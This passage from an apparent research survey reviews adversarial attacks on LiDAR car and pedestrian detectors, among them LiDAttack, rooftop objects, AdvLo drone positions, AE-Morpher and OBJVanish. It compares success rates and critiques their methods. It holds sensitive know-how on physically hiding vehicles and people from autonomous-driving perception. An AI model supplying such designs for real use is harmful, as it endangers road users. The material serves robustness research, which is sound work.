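In *LiDAttack*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) search over a few added points instead of a whole mesh. In a typical attack, they place ten points within 20 cm of the target. Before each query, they build a small object from the points and scan it with a simulated LiDAR, so the detector receives only points that a sensor could return.

The fitness changes during the search. While the detector still recognises the target, fitness is 1 − S, where S is the detector's confidence. Once the target has disappeared, it becomes

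(1 − S) + α/(1 + d₁) + β/(1 + d₂),

where d₁ is the distance of the added points from the target, d₂ is their distance from each other, and α and β are weights. The search then draws the points together and towards the target, which makes the object smaller and less conspicuous.

The genetic part uses 20 candidates and 1,000 generations, or about 20,000 evaluations for one target, and simulated annealing adds more. Chen and colleagues report that ten points were enough to defeat PointPillars on nuScenes for 86% of cars in the easy group, 93% in the moderate group and 99% in the hard group. On KITTI, the rates against PV-RCNN++, a successor to PV-RCNN, were 55%, 73% and 89%.

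### The comparison of July 2026

Chandorkar and colleagues compared LiDAttack with two white-box methods on newer detectors. One is the attack on confidence described earlier, which has separate versions for adding, moving and deleting points. The other, Non End-to-End (NE), weakens the detector's internal features that contribute most to detection and strengthens those that contribute least.

The table shows their results on nuScenes as the percentage drop in AP relative to clean scans. The vulnerable group consists of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

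| Detector | Objects | LiDAttack | Adding | Moving | Deleting | NE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | cars | −0.1 | 3.9 | 65.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| CenterPoint | vulnerable | 0.9 | 21.9 | 85.8 | 31.7 | 41.9 |
| FocalFormer3D | cars | 0.3 | 7.8 | 38.9 | 20.6 | 17.5 |
| FocalFormer3D | vulnerable | 2.6 | 31.8 | 81.5 | 34.8 | 30.1 |
| PillarNeSt | cars | 0.0 | 32.2 | 20.2 | 24.6 | 8.0 |
| PillarNeSt | vulnerable | 0.4 | 54.8 | 38.9 | 41.1 | 19.4 |
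| PointPillars | cars | 0.0 | 85.4 | 10.0 | 25.9 | 8.6 |
| PointPillars | vulnerable | 1.0 | 36.5 | 23.9 | 17.7 | 26.1 |

On Waymo, moving points reduced car AP by 91.0% for CenterPoint and 88.5% for FocalFormer3D, but by only 18.6% for PillarNeSt and 9.4% for PointPillars.

The most effective white-box attack depends on the detector. For cars, PointPillars is the most robust of the four detectors against attacks that only move points, but it loses 85.4% of its AP when points are added. Every attack gives a lower bound on the possible loss, so the largest loss in each row is the most informative. By that measure, PointPillars is the least robust for cars, followed by CenterPoint (65.5%), FocalFormer3D (38.9%) and PillarNeSt (32.2%).

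LiDAttack had almost no effect on any detector. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors are robust against black-box attacks, but a weak result from one search can't establish that. The result also conflicts with the 86 to 99% success rates that Chen and colleagues report for the same type of detector on the same dataset.

One group measures success by AP, which covers all confidence thresholds, while Chen and colleagues use the detector's default threshold. This difference can't explain much of the conflict, because PointPillars' average confidence for cars didn't fall either (it rose by 0.1%).

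A more likely explanation is that the groups ran the attack differently. Chandorkar and colleagues describe LiDAttack as producing a universal noise pattern, but Chen and colleagues optimise the points separately for each target. Applying one pattern to every car would be a much weaker attack. When Gkillas and colleagues ran LiDAttack with up to 1,000 queries per target, it reduced SECOND's mAP on KITTI by a quarter.

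LiDAttack is also more limited, since it adds a few points near the target, while a white-box attack that moves points can change the whole object. The closest white-box equivalent, which adds points, still did far more damage than LiDAttack to the two pillar detectors, but it reduced the AP for cars by only 3.9% on CenterPoint. Isolating the value of the gradient would require giving both attacks the same number of points and the same limits on where to put them.

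### What gradients buy

The most certain advantage of gradients is that they require fewer queries, and this advantage grows with the number of coordinates. With 486 coordinates, a random change is almost at right angles to the gradient. If the loss were linear, the best of 500 random Gaussian changes would lower it by only about 14% as much as a gradient step of the same length. With 30 coordinates, enough for ten points, the figure would be about 55%. Query-based search is therefore much more competitive when the attacker places a few points than when they reshape a large mesh.

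Gradients may also produce smoother shapes. Cao and colleagues report that LiDAR-Adv's objects were smoother than the evolved ones, but they judged this by eye. A plausible reason is that their evolutionary search adds separate noise to each vertex. If the noise's standard deviation of 0.1 is in metres, neighbouring vertices typically move more than 20 cm relative to each other, which is a lot on a 50 cm object. The smoothness penalty can only favour the least bumpy of the resulting shapes. In the gradient attack, the penalty's gradient directly evens out the movements of neighbouring vertices.

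Optimising over many scenes also takes less computation with gradients. The white-box attacker can use a different car at each step, because errors from individual cars partly cancel over many steps. A genetic algorithm has to rank its candidates in every generation, and a candidate can rank highly because it was scored on easy cars. Suppose the loss varies between cars with a standard deviation of 1, and two candidates' true average losses differ by 0.05. If the search scores each candidate on a different set of 100 cars, it ranks the two wrongly about 36% of the time. Scoring all the candidates on the same cars would reduce these errors, but the search would still need many runs per candidate. Tu and colleagues produced universal objects with their genetic algorithm, so gradients aren't necessary for this. Gradients mainly let the attacker use more scenes and try more starting shapes with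 the same amount of computation.

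## Tests on other detectors and against unoptimised shapes

The universal object of Tu and colleagues hides cars that were not used to optimise it, but the attacker needs repeated access to the target detector to find the shape. An attacker without that access has to optimise the shape on a surrogate detector and hope it also works on the target. Judging how well it works also requires a comparison with an unoptimised object of similar size in the same place, since any large object on a car's roof may disturb a detector.

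### Transfer between detectors

Tu and colleagues trained PIXOR twice with different random seeds and optimised an object for each copy. The first copy's object hid 77.3% of cars from the first copy and 53.9% from the second. The second copy's object hid 72.1% from the second and 73.5% from the first. Switching to the other copy therefore reduced the first object's success rate by almost a third but didn't reduce the second's. With thousands of test cars, sampling error is only about one percentage point, so it can't explain this difference. But Tu and colleagues report no repeated searches, and another search on the first copy might have found a shape that transfers better.

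They then compared four detectors, using the genetic algorithm throughout. The table shows the percentage of cars hidden.

| Object optimised on | Tested on PointPillars | PointRCNN | PIXOR | PIXOR (density) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 57.5 | 28.4 | 54.9 | 38.4 |
| PointRCNN | 20.5 | 32.3 | 33.3 | 33.7 |
| PIXOR | 8.2 | 20.1 | 77.3 | 66.0 |
| PIXOR (density) | 7.7 | 20.0 | 66.4 | 80.9 |

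The object optimised against PointPillars hid 54.9% of cars from PIXOR, while the one optimised against PIXOR hid only 8.2% from PointPillars. Tu and colleagues suggest that PointPillars and PointRCNN resist rooftop objects better because they process individual points before collapsing the height dimension. To test this, they replaced PIXOR's input with the learned pillars of PointPillars and kept the rest of the network, which made PIXOR considerably more robust to the attack. This test is better evidence than the comparison in the table, where the detectors differ in many ways, but part of the improvement could be because the attack's search was harder against the modified network.

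The two original versions of PIXOR share most of their weaknesses, but they differ on cars near the sensor. These were the easiest to hide from the density version and the hardest to hide from the version that records only occupied cells.

The table has no row for a plain sphere, so the 8.2% could reflect weak transfer or none. The two PIXOR objects have almost the same success rate on PointPillars (8.2% and 7.7%) and on PointRCNN (20.1% and 20.0%). Such similar rates would be expected if they mostly reflected the presence of a large object on the roof. If so, optimising the shape on PointRCNN raised the success rate on that detector by only about 12 percentage points.

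### Ordinary objects on the roof

Tu and colleagues put six kinds of everyday object on car roofs, first unmodified as a baseline and then optimised against PIXOR.

| Object | Cars hidden, unmodified | Cars hidden, optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% |

An unmodified couch made PIXOR miss almost a quarter of the cars it had found before. This partly supports Zhang, Hou and Yuan, who attribute the success of rooftop attacks to a lack of relevant training data. But unfamiliar cargo can't be the whole explanation, because the optimised couch hid three times as many cars, even though a separate shape classifier still recognised it as a couch.

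It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the couch's shape. The optimiser could turn the couch to any heading as well as move each vertex by up to 3 cm, and turning a couch from lengthwise to crosswise changes far more of the scan than denting it by 3 cm. A fairer baseline would be the unmodified couch in its most harmful pose, but Tu and colleagues don't report that result.

### One protocol for five detectors

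In July 2025, Cheng and colleagues set out to make such comparisons reproducible, because few earlier teams had shared their code. They tested the five detectors described earlier, using public pre-trained weights. They optimised objects on one part of KITTI and tested them on another, using 25,844 cars with more than ten points each. Their baseline was Tu and colleagues' white-box attack with its original settings. The code for fitting car models was unavailable, so they trained a replacement on a different collection of cars.

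On PointPillars, the reproduced attack was much weaker than the original. Tu and colleagues hid 57.5% of cars, judged by bird's-eye-view boxes, while the reproduction lowered bird's-eye-view AP by only 12.2%. The measures differ, because AP still counts a correct box with low confidence, whereas a detector's normal cut-off would discard it. Tu and colleagues also used the genetic algorithm and a version of PointPillars that takes no intensity input. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

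Cheng and colleagues compared three kinds of loss. A mislocalisation loss lowers the IoU of the relevant boxes, which pushes them off the car. A misrecognition loss lowers their scores and treats each box's IoU as a fixed weight. With a comprehensive loss, the gradient can change both the scores and the IoU.

In the misrecognition losses, a box with logit s and score σ(s) can contribute −log(1 − σ(s)), σ(s) (the score loss) or s (the logit loss). All three fall as the detector becomes less confident, but they weight boxes differently. Their derivatives with respect to s are σ(s), σ(s)·(1 − σ(s)) and 1. These are 0.99, 0.0099 and 1 for a box with a score of 0.99, and 0.5, 0.25 and 1 for a borderline box with a score of 0.5. The score loss therefore gives the borderline box about 25 times the weight of the confident one, while the logit loss weights them equally. Only these relative weights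 matter, because the attack divides each gradient by its length.

Voxel R-CNN's 3D AP fell by 30 to 31% whichever loss was used, while PointRCNN's fell by 24 to 38% depending on the loss. For PointPillars, the choice of loss affected bird's-eye-view AP, which fell by 23 to 26% with losses that only lowered the scores and by 16 to 18% with losses that moved the boxes, whether or not they also lowered the scores.

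Most of the new method's advantage over Tu and colleagues' method on these detectors seems to come from the optimiser and its tuning. Tu and colleagues used the misrecognition loss with the logarithm and IoU weights, which was tested with both optimisers. With Adam and the original settings, this loss reduced the 3D AP of PointPillars by 36.3%, of PointRCNN by 22.4% and of Voxel R-CNN by 21.5%. With plain gradient descent and a step size chosen for each detector, it reduced them by 46.5%, 34.2% and 30.2%. Adam might have done better if its learning rate had also been chosen for each detector.

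Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of vertices in the starting sphere from 12 to 642 and found that 162 worked best. More vertices give the attacker more freedom but make the triangles smaller, so more of them lie between the rays and have no gradient.

### The plain sphere as a baseline

The team's most useful addition is a test of the unoptimised starting sphere, placed on the roof. The table shows the percentage of AP each detector lost on KITTI. The new method is gradient descent with the logit loss.

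| Detector | Sphere, 3D | Tu et al., 3D | New, 3D | Sphere, from above | Tu et al., from above | New, from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26.3 | 36.3 | 44.3 | 7.1 | 12.2 | 23.6 |
| PointRCNN | 15.3 | 22.4 | 37.3 | 10.2 | 15.5 | 26.7 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5 | 7.0 | 30.7 | 6.5 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2 | 21.5 | 29.8 | 1.2 | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| SECOND | 9.6 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 7.8 |

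In 3D, the sphere alone caused 37% (Voxel R-CNN) to 70% (PV-RCNN) of the damage that the new method caused. If a study reported only the optimised object, readers would attribute this share to the optimisation too.

The sphere had much less effect when boxes were judged from above, probably because the extra points on the roof mainly stretched the predicted boxes upwards. This helps reconcile the result with that of Tu and colleagues, who judged boxes only from above and found that the plain sphere had little effect on PIXOR. For Voxel R-CNN, the optimised shape reduced AP from above by 15.0% and the sphere by 1.2%, so the shape clearly matters on this measure.

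On PV-RCNN, Tu and colleagues' method reduced 3D AP by 7.0%, while the unoptimised sphere it starts from reduced it by 21.5%. Minimising the loss on the training cars evidently didn't lower AP on the test cars any further. According to Cheng and colleagues, earlier attacks typically apply the loss to a two-stage detector's first-stage proposals, which the second stage can then correct. The new method applied it to the second stage and did much better, but it also changed the optimiser, so the cause remains uncertain.

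Cheng and colleagues then tested the same objects on KITTI-CARLA, a simulated dataset that imitates KITTI. It has point labels but no boxes, so they ran each detector on the clean scans and treated any box that overlapped a car's points by more than 70% as ground truth. The CARLA figures therefore measure how much an object changes a detector's output from its output on the clean scans, and aren't comparable with the KITTI figures.

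On PV-RCNN, the sphere reduced 3D AP by 41.2%, more than Tu and colleagues' method (27.9%) or the new method with either the score loss (38.7%) or the logit loss (40.5%). On SECOND, the sphere reduced it by 47.0%, compared with 41.3% for Tu and colleagues' method, 46.1% for the score loss and 46.0% for the logit loss. On Voxel R-CNN, the sphere and the new method both reduced it by about 32%. For these three detectors, optimising the shape on KITTI gave no advantage over the sphere in the simulated scans. On PointRCNN, however, the logit-loss object reduced AP by 61.9%, compared with 48.3% for the sphere.

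The object's shape also affected PointPillars' detection when Cheng and colleagues put the objects on cars in four CARLA driving scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in or one car following another. PointPillars' average AP across the four scenarios was 0.59 without an object, 0.51 with the sphere, 0.48 with Tu and colleagues' object and 0.34 with either of the new objects.

Adding random noise to the scans made the sphere much more harmful. The averages became 0.66 without an object, 0.36 with the sphere, 0.32 with the older method's object, and 0.21 and 0.22 with the new ones. Oddly, noise improved detection when no object was present, perhaps because it made the simulated scans more like the real ones PointPillars had trained on. The share of the damage that comes from the optimised shape depends heavily on the simulator's settings.

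### When another detector's object works better

Some of the objects that Cheng and colleagues optimised on PointRCNN worked better against PointPillars than those they optimised on PointPillars. Their transfer table is labelled inconsistently. According to the caption, the columns are the detectors used for optimisation (the sources) and the rows are the detectors tested (the targets), but the row labels are headed "Source Model".

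The rows must be the source detectors, because each row also states which loss function and which stage produced the object, and these details make sense only for the detector used in the optimisation. The results support this reading. The Voxel R-CNN rows contain 3D losses of about 24% in the PointPillars column, 16% in the PointRCNN column and 10% in the SECOND column, close to the plain sphere's effect on each of these detectors (26%, 15% and 10%). This match is easy to explain if objects made on Voxel R-CNN transfer no better than a sphere, but it would be a coincidence if the rows were the targets.

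The results for two targets are below, again as percentages of AP lost on KITTI. PointRCNN has two stages, and the attacker can apply the loss to either.

| Object | PointPillars, 3D | PointPillars, from above | SECOND, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sphere | 26.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| Optimised on the target, score loss | 44.0 | 23.3 | 17.5 |
| Optimised on the target, logit loss | 44.3 | 23.6 | 17.2 |
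| Optimised on PointRCNN, first stage, score loss | 49.4 | 17.4 | 9.7 |
| Optimised on PointRCNN, first stage, logit loss | 47.6 | 16.2 | 24.9 |
| Optimised on PointRCNN, second stage, score loss | 57.3 | 24.4 | 26.7 |
| Optimised on PointRCNN, second stage, logit loss | 42.7 | 10.4 | 21.1 |

For each target, three of the four PointRCNN objects reduced 3D AP more than the white-box attack did. The best of them reduced PointPillars' 3D AP by 57.3%, compared with 46.5% for the best white-box result that Cheng and colleagues report with any loss function.

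A white-box attacker could also have used the PointRCNN object, since it started from the same sphere and obeyed the same size limits. The strongest possible white-box attack on PointPillars therefore reduces its 3D AP by at least 57.3%, and the measured 44.3% understates its vulnerability by at least 13 percentage points. Athalye and colleagues also list a transferred attack that beats a white-box one among the warning signs of a misleading gradient.

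Two explanations are plausible. The optimiser may have become stuck, partly because its gradient does not account for points moving between pillars or for rays that start or stop hitting the object. Or it may have minimised its loss, but the loss was a poor substitute for 3D AP.

The bird's-eye-view results favour the second explanation. The best PointRCNN object reduced PointPillars' AP by 24.4% in that view, which is hardly more than the white-box figures in the table and less than the 25.5% that Tu and colleagues' loss achieved with gradient descent. Almost all of the extra damage therefore concerns the height of the boxes, which a loss that only lowers scores doesn't target. Calculating the white-box loss for the PointRCNN object would help decide between the two explanations. A lower value than for PointPillars' own object would mean that the optimiser had failed to find a better shape,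 while a higher value would mean that the loss function was the problem. Cheng and colleagues don't report this value, nor do they try starting the white-box attack from the PointRCNN object.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that objects optimised against easier-to-attack detectors transfer better. The difference in step size could also explain this result. Each step for PointRCNN was 100 times as long as for Voxel R-CNN, so a PointRCNN object could move 100 times as far from the sphere in the same number of steps. Small changes were enough to fool Voxel R-CNN, but were perhaps too small to affect other detectors. They also found that objects covering a larger area from above transferred better when they measured AP from above, which fits the idea that the size of the change matters.

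Letting the attacker query the target did not reliably help. The attacker kept a surrogate's step only if it lowered the target's loss on the current scan. With PointPillars as the surrogate, the resulting objects reduced Voxel R-CNN's 3D AP by 11.1%, no more than the plain sphere did, whereas objects transferred without any queries reduced it by about 16%. The rule discards steps that help on average but fail on the current scan. Averaging the check over many scans would probably work better, but it would take more queries.

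In Cheng and colleagues' query test, PointRCNN did better than PointPillars on all three targets that the two surrogates share, although the researchers call PointPillars the most effective surrogate. With the better of its two stages, PointRCNN reduced the 3D AP of PV-RCNN by 24.4%, Voxel R-CNN by 15.6% and SECOND by 17.9%, compared with 22.6%, 11.1% and 15.3% for PointPillars.

Attacks that move individual points show a similar pattern. Zhang, Hou and Yuan found that perturbations computed on PointRCNN and 3DSSD, two detectors that process raw points, transferred well to other detectors. Against voxel detectors, perturbations computed on a network for a different task did significantly more damage than the direct white-box attack. A source network that gives each point its own gradient can vary the perturbation more than a voxel detector, where points share gradients. Perturbations from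 a different dataset were mostly no better than direct ones.

An attacker can also combine several surrogates. The frustum attack of You and colleagues, using a joint saliency map from PointPillars and SECOND, hid 99.44% of the targets from PointPillars with 30 frustums. With a joint map from KITTI and nuScenes, it hid 96.90% on nuScenes with 20 frustums. Because that many frustums cover much of a car and the rates are already close to 100%, these results show little about how much combining surrogates adds.

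### Optimising positions instead of shapes

If a plain sphere can achieve much of an attack's effect, an attacker might do better to optimise an object's position than its shape. In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for a few positions around a car where any reflective object would hide it from the detector. Their method, AdvLo, uses only the detector's outputs.

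AdvLo first tries many random sets of positions and inserts a few points at each position. Let L(X) be the highest confidence of any box that overlaps the car when there are points at the positions in X. A position in X then receives the score

exp(L₀ − L(X)) × mean of exp(L(X without R) − L(X)),

where L₀ is the confidence before the attack and R runs over random groups of positions that include the one being scored. The first factor measures how much the whole set helps, and the second how much the attack loses without this position. Suppose a set lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.4. If removing a position's groups raises it to 0.7 on average, the score is about e^0.5 × e^0.3 = 2.2. If removing them changes nothing, the score is 1.6. AdvLo keeps the highest-scoring positions that still lower the confidence when added one by one.

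On 200 KITTI scans, AdvLo hid the target car from PIXOR in 93% of cases, using 5.3 positions on average. A search that tried fewer positions at a time succeeded in 77% of cases with 3.1 positions. On 100 scans per detector, the success rate was 89% for Frustum-PointNet, 74% for PointPillars and 71% for VoxelNet, an early voxel detector. A car counted as hidden if no box near it had a confidence of at least 0.7, so some "hidden" cars may still have had a box with a confidence of 0.6.

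Zhu and colleagues compared AdvLo with Tu and colleagues' rooftop object on the same 200 scans. The table shows the percentage of cars hidden from PIXOR after the researchers moved or distorted the objects.

| Change to the objects | Optimised rooftop shape | Optimised positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 82 |
| Moved by 15 cm | 43 | 78 |
| Moved by 20 cm | 40 | 77 |
| Distorted by 5 cm | 54 | 82 |
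| Distorted by 10 cm | 48 | 82 |

Distorting the rooftop object by 5 cm lowered its success rate by 23 percentage points, so the attack depended on fine details of the shape. The optimised positions were hardly affected. The comparison isn't quite fair, because AdvLo inserts random clusters of points during its search, which favours positions that tolerate variation. Tu and colleagues' optimisation varies the cars but doesn't account for errors in placing or making the object. Averaging over those errors too, much as Cao and colleagues averaged over positions, might have made the rooftop shape more tolerant.

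Only the objects are arbitrary, since a search still chooses their positions. When Zhu and colleagues put points at the positions with the lowest scores, PIXOR became slightly more confident that a car was there. The most harmful positions lay around the edges of the car, where extra points change its outline. Points at the centre of the roof, where Tu's and Cheng's teams put their objects, had less effect. Their results may therefore understate what an object of the same size could do elsewhere on the car.

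Two drones at positions found by AdvLo hid a real car from PIXOR in 88.5% of 801 frames as a LiDAR-equipped car approached at about 2 m/s. The rate was about 80% at 5 to 10 m and close to 100% at 20 to 30 m, where the target returned fewer points. Zhu and colleagues calculated the positions from scans they recorded around the same target car, and they acknowledge that positions found on one street may not work on another. OBJVanish later ran a similar search over arrangements of ordinary objects, with pedestrians as the targets.

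## Simulator drives and physical trials

In the AdvLo team's digital tests, moving an optimised rooftop shape by 15 cm or distorting it by 5 cm removed much of its effect. A real scan can also weaken the attack, even if the object is an exact copy of the digital model, because the rays hit different parts of it whenever the sensor moves.

### Where the rays land

If a sensor's lines are 0.4 degrees apart, the gap between them at a distance d is d·tan 0.4°. This is about 10 cm at 15 m and 28 cm at 40 m, so an object half a metre tall gets about five lines at 15 m and about two at 40 m. A shape optimised on scans with five rows of points may have little effect when the scan has only two.

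The lines also slide over the surface as the car approaches. A line that points 1 degree above the horizontal hits a rooftop object 26 cm above the sensor's height at 15 m, but only 17 cm above it at 10 m. If braking makes the front of the car dip by 0.2 degrees, every line moves by half the gap between neighbouring lines.

A shift in where a ray lands changes the measured range more when the surface slants sharply away from the sensor. If a spike projects 20 cm over 5 cm of height, a ray that lands 3 cm higher or lower changes the measured range by 12 cm. On a flat face turned towards the sensor, the same shift barely changes the range.

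### LiDAR-Adv on the road

For the physical test of LiDAR-Adv in 2019, Cao and colleagues printed a full-size copy of an object they had optimised for many positions and orientations. They put it on a road, drove past it in a car with a 64-line Velodyne sensor, and ran the scans through Apollo 2.0. Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames. When they repeated the drive with an ordinary box of the same size in the same place, Apollo detected it in 12 of 18 frames.

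Successive frames are very similar, so the test is closer to a comparison of one drive past each object than to a series of independent trials. If the frames were independent and Apollo missed each object in a third of them, the chance of 36 misses in a row would be less than one in 10¹⁷. The drives also differed in speed, so they produced different numbers of frames.

Apollo failed in every frame, so its tracker never had a detection to follow. This is more serious than a high average failure rate would be. With the box, the 12 detections would probably have let a tracker follow it through the six misses. However, those misses show that Apollo 2.0 had trouble with small obstacles even without an attack.

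### AE-Morpher and the missed vertices

Zhu and colleagues measured how many rooftop-style attacks that work in digital tests also work in a simulated scan. For each of two detectors, they made 200 objects, mostly following Tu and colleagues' method, all of which hid a car at 15 m in digital tests. When they attached the objects to the back of a car in the SVL driving simulator, only 46% still hid the car from PointPillars at the same distance.

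They attribute the loss to the way these attacks shape a mesh. The optimiser moves the vertices, but most rays hit the faces between them. If the surface is jagged, a ray that lands beside an important vertex measures a quite different range from one that hits it. As a check, they scanned a figurine and a plain box while moving the LiDAR back and forth. The figurine's point cloud changed considerably, and the box's hardly at all.

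This explanation may apply less well to other attacks. Zhu and colleagues describe a digital scan made up of the vertices that the rays would reach, whereas Tu and colleagues computed where each ray meets a triangle, so their optimisation took the faces into account. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from a simplified digital scan, and objects optimised with exact intersections might have stayed effective more often.

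AE-Morpher, the group's remedy, modifies a finished adversarial shape. It identifies the vertices that matter for the attack at several distances and replaces the surface around them with flat faces turned towards the sensor. The sensor then measures almost the same range even if a ray lands slightly off target. The method also removes details that contribute little to the attack. The table shows the percentage of the 200 objects that still hid the car in the simulator.

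| Detector | Shape | 10 m | 14 m | 15 m | 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | original | 46.5 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 34.5 |
| PointPillars | rebuilt | 51.5 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 41.0 |
| PointRCNN | original | 38.5 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 44.5 |
| PointRCNN | rebuilt | 41.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 50.5 |

The gains are large at 14 and 15 m but are 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points at 10 and 16 m. With 200 objects per group, differences this small could arise by chance if the groups were unrelated. A paired comparison of each object before and after rebuilding would be more sensitive. The rebuilt objects' survival on PointPillars halved from 15 to 16 m, so flat faces did not make the attack independent of distance.

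Zhu and colleagues also simulated approaches with five of the objects, using PointPillars in Apollo 7.0. When the car started 10 m away and stopped at 2 m, the detector missed the target in 98% of frames with the rebuilt shapes, compared with 59% with the originals. From 20 m, the average miss rates were 86% and 71%. The rebuilt shapes also caused more misses when the car approached in the next lane, by about 24 percentage points.

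If the detector's miss rate at close range was similar in the longer and shorter drives, the two averages for the rebuilt shapes imply that it missed the target in only about three quarters of frames between 20 and 10 m. A car approaching from 20 m would then usually detect the target several times before losing it, which would give a tracker detections to retain.

Seen from behind, the original objects covered about as much area as the rear of a car, and the rebuilt ones about a third as much. Objects of this size can block many of the LiDAR returns from the target. The simulated comparison has no unoptimised object of similar size, so it doesn't separate the effect of blocking from that of the shape.

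### AE-Morpher outside the simulator

In the first physical trial, held at night, Zhu and colleagues put a rebuilt object on a car's roof and slowly moved a 16-line LiDAR towards the car from about 12 m away. PointPillars missed the car in 71.4% of frames. When the roof carried an ordinary piece of the same material instead, PointPillars consistently detected the car. If that piece was similar in size to the rebuilt object, the sparse scan or the mere presence of cargo is unlikely to have caused the misses.

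In a daytime trial with another car, the researchers placed the object on the boot lid instead of the roof. PointPillars missed the car in 80.8% of frames between 12 and 3 m. They suggest that larger flat faces may have helped the attack, but the car and the object's position had changed too.

The success rates were lower than in most of the simulated approaches. Zhu and colleagues give three possible reasons: they could not attach the objects in the best positions, the real scene was more complex, and the real sensor had 16 lines instead of 64. If a 16-line sensor spaces its lines 2 degrees apart, they are 42 cm apart at 12 m, where the approach starts, and 10 cm apart at 3 m, where it ends. One or two lines would then hit a half-metre object at the start and about five at the end. The trials changed all three conditions at once, so they can't show which mattered most.

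Zhu and colleagues designed their objects for a distance of 15 m because they take this as the braking distance at 50 km/h. Both physical trials began at about 12 m, when a car travelling at that speed towards a stationary target should already have been braking. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so 12 m corresponds to about 45 km/h, before allowing for any reaction time. The trials are therefore most relevant to slower traffic and don't show whether the object would prevent detection early enough to matter at higher speeds.

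### Simulation as a substitute for road tests

Cheng and colleagues also printed one of the rooftop objects from their simulator, put it on a small car and scanned it with a LiDAR-equipped car. They describe the attack as successful, which shows that it can work on a real scan. They give no success rate, so it is unclear how often it works, and they report no result for an unoptimised object.

They left physical tests out of their standard protocol because they are complex, costly and hard to standardise. They propose simulation as a practical replacement, which makes comparisons between attacks much easier to repeat. However, a single demonstration can't establish whether simulation predicts real success rates.

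The new objects' advantage over a plain sphere also depends on the simulated scenario. When another vehicle cut in, the sphere lowered PointPillars' AP from 0.61 to 0.58, while the new objects lowered it to 0.33 and 0.36. When the car was following another vehicle and had to avoid an obstacle, the sphere lowered AP from 0.71 to 0.52, and the new objects lowered it to 0.44 and 0.42.

The sphere did much more damage in the noisy version of these scenarios, in which Cheng and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the unit is metres, these errors are several times those of a typical vehicle LiDAR, which are a few centimetres. This result may therefore be weak evidence of the sphere's effect on real roads.

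### Pedestrians who carry objects

OBJVanish, from October 2025, hides pedestrians by choosing what they carry and how they hold it. In the CARLA study where Li and colleagues changed the intensity of simulated pedestrians, they also masked parts of some pedestrians in one of two ways, which they call changes in topology and connectivity, and gave others objects such as boxes and umbrellas to carry. The table shows detection rates in per cent, averaged here over the three scenes.

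| Detector | Unchanged | Topology | Connectivity | Carried objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 90.7 | 50.4 | 81.0 | 34.9 |
| IA-SSD | 83.8 | 21.8 | 68.8 | 31.0 |
| SAFDNet | 94.2 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 30.0 |
| VoxelNeXt | 84.6 | 84.5 | 69.9 | 21.5 |
| HEDNet | 86.9 | 84.1 | 75.5 | 22.2 |
| PDV | 80.4 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 14.1 |

Carried objects alone lowered the average detection rate from 87% to 26%. The change in topology had a large effect only on PointRCNN and IA-SSD, the two detectors that process raw points. Li and colleagues based their attack on carried objects because these affected all six detectors.

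Some of these failures may be poorly fitted boxes rather than missed people. A detection counts only if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. If a detector draws one box around a person and a large object together, its IoU with the person's true box may be too low to count, even though the car would still have detected something there.

Li and colleagues covered part of each simulated pedestrian with a plain cube. The average attack success rate was 80.4% when the cube covered the torso, 78.1% for the feet and 52.3% for the head. Blocking part of a pedestrian can therefore hide them from these detectors, even when the blocking object's shape has not been optimised.

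### Gradients through a text prompt

In OBJVanish, each combination of a verb, an object and a pose gives a text description i, which a fixed text encoder turns into a set of numbers Eᵢ. Choosing one description is a discrete step with no gradient, so the method blends them:

E = Σ wᵢ·Eᵢ.

Each weight wᵢ is the product of a weight for the verb, one for the object and one for the pose. The method computes these three weights with Gumbel-softmax, a function that favours a single choice but still has a gradient. A generative model turns the blend E into a 3D figure, and a differentiable renderer adds the figure's points to a scan. The attacker can then backpropagate the gradient of the detector's confidence to the weights.

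The loss is the highest confidence among the boxes that overlap the person with an IoU above 0.5, with the loss held at a minimum of 0.1. Once the confidence falls below 0.1, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero, so the optimiser receives no further signal. This contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that the minimum keeps the gradient flowing.

The published settings also make it hard to see how the optimiser changes the choice of words. The optimiser is Adam, run for 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, and it typically changes each parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step. Over the whole run, the scores behind the weights could then move by about 0.03. Two words that started with equal weights could end up with weights about 6% apart, unless the function's settings greatly magnified small differences.

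Optimising the prompts nevertheless raised the reported success rate substantially, from 71.0% with random prompts to 87.7% with the full method. Li and colleagues optimised the prompts against PointRCNN and averaged the rate over all six detectors. Optimising only the verb gave 62.8%, which is worse than random prompts, and optimising the verb and the object gave 77.3%.

The attack can therefore achieve most of its success without gradients. There may also be few enough descriptions to test them all. Combining 13 objects with, for example, ten verbs and ten poses would give 1,300 descriptions, far fewer than the queries a genetic algorithm needs to reshape a mesh.

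Li and colleagues report a success rate against PointRCNN in CARLA of 94.6% for OBJVanish and 79.3% for their reimplementation of Tu and colleagues' attack. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from text prompts, because OBJVanish can put a large object in front of the person, while the older method can only reshape a mesh within limits.

### OBJVanish on a test field

For the physical trial, Li and colleagues parked a car with a 128-line LiDAR on a test field for autonomous vehicles. Five people took part, one of whom carried objects in arrangements chosen using the method. The trial covered ten poses. The team also collected and labelled about 5,000 real scans, which it used to fine-tune the detectors.

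An attack counted as successful if the detector produced no box for the person or only boxes with an IoU below 0.1. This is a strict criterion for hiding a person, since even a badly placed box can make the attack a failure. The table shows success rates in per cent. In the first three columns the person walks towards the car, and in the last the person walks across its view.

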